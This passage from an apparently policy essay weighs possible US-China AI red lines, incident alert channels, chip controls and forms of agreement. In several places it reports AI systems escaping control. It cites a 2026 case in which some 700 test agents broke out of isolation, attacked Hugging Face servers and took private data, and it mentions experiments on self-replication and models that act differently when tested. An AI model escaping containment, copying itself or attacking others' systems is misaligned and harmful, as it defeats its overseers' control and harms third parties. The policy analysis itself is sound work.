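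One forecaster said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Suppose two governments ban any model that can complete on its own a software project that would take a person 40 hours. Testers could check for this, but a developer could stay within the limit by dividing its AI research among models that can each manage only 30-hour projects. The ban could also cover a model that does nothing but rewrite old payroll systems.

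The governments could instead ban "uncontrolled self-improvement", a phrase that describes the danger but doesn't specify anything testers could measure. Developers constantly use software to improve other software, and an inspector could not tell which improvement violated the ban.

Local officials can meet China's farmland red line with poor land, but the central government can tighten the rules whenever it notices. Two rival governments would have to renegotiate an AI agreement each time developers found a way around a threshold, and AI changes much faster than farmland. They could reduce this problem by keeping the forbidden outcome fixed in the agreement and letting technical experts update the tests.

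It is also difficult to decide when to draw a red line. One interviewee said that a line drawn too early would hold back useful work, while one drawn too late would not help when people needed it. A former researcher at a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That is a decent argument for crude rules between governments that distrust each other, because neither can easily reinterpret them.

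Almost all the researchers favoured transparency, such as compulsory reports on how much AI research has been automated. Reports don't require guessing the right threshold in advance, but they don't stop anything by themselves, and both governments would closely guard information about their most advanced research.

The interviews are better evidence of what the arguments are than of how many researchers accept them. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, did not choose them at random, and had little evidence on opinion in China.

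### Four candidate lines

| Candidate line | Do both sides share the concern? | Can they define it? | Could they see a breach? | What would each give up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launch | Yes, in the 2024 statement | Yes for the final decision; hardly for AI's advice before it | Almost never | Both: fully automatic retaliation |
| AI help with biological weapons | Largely | Partly; existing tests are rough substitutes | Often, once a model is public | China: some open-weight releases; US: some access to its best models |
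| Uncontrolled self-replication | Probably; experts more clearly than governments | Fairly well, for the act of copying | Sometimes, in cloud and network records | Both: some freedom for AI agents |
| AI research beyond human oversight | Only partly | Badly | Rarely, inside a laboratory | US: a way to keep its lead; China: a way to catch up |

The nuclear line is the easiest to sign, because Xi and Biden have already agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country could verify the other's compliance, since the relevant software is part of its most secret systems. But a leader has little reason to cheat by letting a machine make that decision. The main temptation would be automatic retaliation in case a surprise attack killed the leadership, which might appeal more to China because it has far fewer warheads. A line that also covered AI in warning systems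 would do more good, but each side would have to reveal how those systems work.

Both countries have already renounced biological weapons by joining the Biological Weapons Convention. The difficulty is deciding how much help from a model is too much. The best evidence would come from uplift studies with novices, but the governments might not want to exchange the details, which could help an attacker.

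A biological line would also affect the two countries unequally. American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model and try to misuse it, but Chinese testers have much less access to closed American models. The same threshold would block more Chinese releases, because few safeguards survive the release of a model's weights. Beijing could fairly object, especially since Xinhua's report on the Shenzhen summit bases the whole relationship on "respect, fairness and reciprocity" (尊重、公平、对等).

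Self-replication looks like the best candidate for a new agreement. The governments could prohibit an AI system from starting a working copy of itself on any computer where its operator has not authorised one. Banning the act would be better than banning the ability, because Fudan's experiments suggest that mid-range models already have part of the ability. Few companies would lose money, since customers rarely want software that spreads without permission. An escaped copy may also leave traces in another country's networks.

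The line should also cover escapes that don't involve self-replication. Wang Zhiyuan's (2026) commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (what China and the US actually discussed on AI), describes a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI test agents. Some 700 of them broke out of their isolated environment, attacked the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and obtained private data. Wang does not mention any agent copying itself, so a rule that covered only replication might have missed the incident.

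A red line on automated AI research might be the most valuable and would be the hardest to agree on. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of such research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. A foreign government cannot test a model it does not know exists. One researcher at a leading company said it would be "a nightmare to get people to verify" that they were following the rules.

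The concern may also be weaker in China. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there either did not think an intelligence explosion was possible or thought it was years away, and that Chinese AI companies mainly wanted to make money from applications. TC260's 2026 warning about self-improving models suggests that at least some official experts have since become more worried.

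Under a red-line agreement, both sides would give up a possible advantage. Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reports. A Chinese official who fears falling behind has a similar reason to keep developing AI. For now, the most the two sides might accept is a regular exchange of general information about how much of their AI research is automated.

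### When is an incident serious enough to report?

The same questions apply to the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September. According to Wang, American media reported that it would cover only AI incidents that might seriously threaten national security, such as sabotage by an uncontrolled AI, attacks on critical infrastructure and cases involving weapons of mass destruction.

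A high threshold for warnings makes sense, because officials who were warned about every incident would soon stop reading the warnings. Wang cites Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which recorded 1,664 incidents of AI acting out of control between February and 9 August 2026, most of which did no real damage.

But someone has to decide which incidents are serious. A government that judges its own incidents can keep quiet about the embarrassing ones. Wang argues that if Washington wrote the definition alone, it could use the channel as leverage whenever it liked. A joint definition would be fairer, but the negotiators would have to agree on which of the Party's 20 security fields it covered.

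The Hugging Face attack shows how many people would have to act before one government warned the other. OpenAI would have to notice the escape and tell the American government, which would have to decide that a break-in at a private company concerned Beijing. A Chinese company in the same position would tell its regulators and leave them to warn Washington, particularly if the incident involved an undisclosed software flaw, which the company is not allowed to report to most organisations abroad. The company might delay to protect its reputation, and officials might hesitate to reveal a weakness.

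An alert could also make matters worse. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond to an alert, so either could mistake a technical failure for an attack (EconoTimes). Suppose a runaway American agent shuts down a Chinese port, and Washington calls to say it was an accident. The call might calm Beijing, or Beijing might take it for a cover story. The evidence would be in an American company's records, which Chinese officials could not inspect. Wang contrasts this with nuclear warheads, which inspectors and satellites can count.

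Yuyuan Tantian wants firm rules on reporting and argues that without reports nobody can collect enough cases to understand how the risks develop. That is a good reason to make reporting routine, but penalties for late reports could backfire, because a government that had missed a deadline might deny the incident altogether.

In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, suggests a gentler start with "selective sharing" of limited information, including discussions of incidents that are already public. This would not help in the first hours of a crisis, but officials could take a few known cases, such as the Hugging Face attack or the mistaken intelligence about a merchant ship, and compare whether each side would have sent a warning. They would learn more about what the other side considers serious than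 they would from debating the meaning of "serious".

### Does China have too many red lines?

Roach thinks China weakens its warnings by issuing so many. If a government calls many things non-negotiable, other countries can't tell which ones matter most, and any compromise looks like surrender. A rival may mistake a warning for a bluff, ignore it, and start a conflict that neither side wanted. Roach accepts that the United States has many red lines too, but he thinks the problem is worse in China.

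He is not writing about AI, but his criticism applies to it too. If Beijing treated every limit on AI as an attack on China's right to development, it would have little to negotiate.

A reader commenting on Roach's essay defends the four red lines that Xi gave Biden as a "sovereignty architecture". The reader treats Taiwan, human rights, the political system and development as parts of one demand, that the United States accept China as a sovereign state and stop trying to reshape it. Beijing may well see them this way too. But this view makes Roach's problem worse, because a concession on one red line would then threaten the other three.

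A mutual limit on AI would differ from a warning like the one Xi gave about Taiwan. Xi asks only the other side to hold back, while a ban on self-replicating AI would restrain both countries. If Beijing helped write the limit, it could also present it as an exercise of sovereignty. Using the word 红线 (red line) for both might still cause confusion, but negotiators could avoid it, as they did in the nuclear statement.

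Roach's tests for a diplomatic warning also apply to an AI agreement. The doctrine mainly helps China meet the test of domestic backing, because Xi can order Chinese developers to comply. It does much less to define a breach or establish what the other country may do in response.

### Chips, copying and trust

On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. According to AsiaOne, the best chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, from Nvidia's second tier. The summit was friendly, but Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that large disputes over chips and export controls remained.

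These restrictions make Chinese officials more likely to see an American safety proposal as another attempt to hold China back. They also make verification harder. Training the most powerful models takes large numbers of advanced chips, which are easier to count than software, so a treaty could use chip records to show who can train such models. Export controls may slow Chinese AI, but they also give China a reason to hide its chips and make its own, which leaves Americans with less information about China's AI. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own supply.

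The accusations of copying also damage trust. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, of distillation, or training on American models' answers. China's foreign ministry rejected the charge. Distillation and thorough safety testing both involve sending a model thousands of questions and recording the answers, so an American company that fears copying has a reason to refuse Chinese testers. A red line would also need the accused companies' cooperation.

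Neither dispute stopped the talks. Negotiators left chip controls out of the September meeting where Bessent proposed the alert system, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The leaders agreed on a dialogue less than three weeks after the copying accusations. Keeping the subjects apart seems to work for agreements that involve only small concessions, but it would probably fail for one that let foreigners into laboratories or required a company to stop work.

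Trade disputes could also disrupt the talks, because AI officials met under the two countries' trade mechanism. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. If the truce collapsed, the AI dialogue might stop too.

The gap between the best Chinese and American models has also narrowed. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that it was about 3 per cent on benchmark scores after a DeepSeek release in September, down from about 15 per cent early in the year. Dangerous abilities will therefore soon reach Chinese models, which gives Washington more reason to want China to accept limits. But Washington also has less of a lead to spare if it slows down, and it is hard to say which will matter more.

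### Four kinds of agreement

Parallel national rules would suit the doctrine best. Each government would write the same limit into its own law and enforce it with its own officials, so neither would have to admit inspectors. China could add the limit to its filing process. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that California could act first, build trust and a framework, and let the approach spread. But California cannot commit the federal government. Each country would still have to trust the other's enforcement, though outsiders could at least compare the published rules.

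Shared tests would help the two sides agree on what they are limiting. Matt Sheehan said at the Brookings event where Chan spoke that technical exchanges could improve safety without binding either side. His examples were tests for loss of control, ways to examine models that behave differently when they detect a test, and isolated environments that actually contain a model. These are good places to start, because each country benefits if the other's models stay contained. Tests for hacking or biological weapons are riskier to share, since an attacker can learn what to do from a good test.

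Incident notice could limit the damage when prevention fails, though Abiri points out that it works only after something has gone wrong. A warning might help contain an escaped AI agent within hours, but it would be much less useful after someone had released a pathogen.

Of the four, only a verified treaty would give each side good evidence that the other was complying, but it is also the least likely. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at Brookings that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that such talks need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump, while in Shenzhen, opposed global rules that might constrain AI.

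But some verification does not need inspectors. Each government can test any model the other country's companies make available to it, and cloud providers can search their own machines for escaped copies. A narrow treaty on public models and escaped systems could rely on this evidence, provided American companies gave Chinese testers enough access to make the testing reciprocal. It would not cover the models that companies keep to themselves, where automated AI research is most likely to get out of control.
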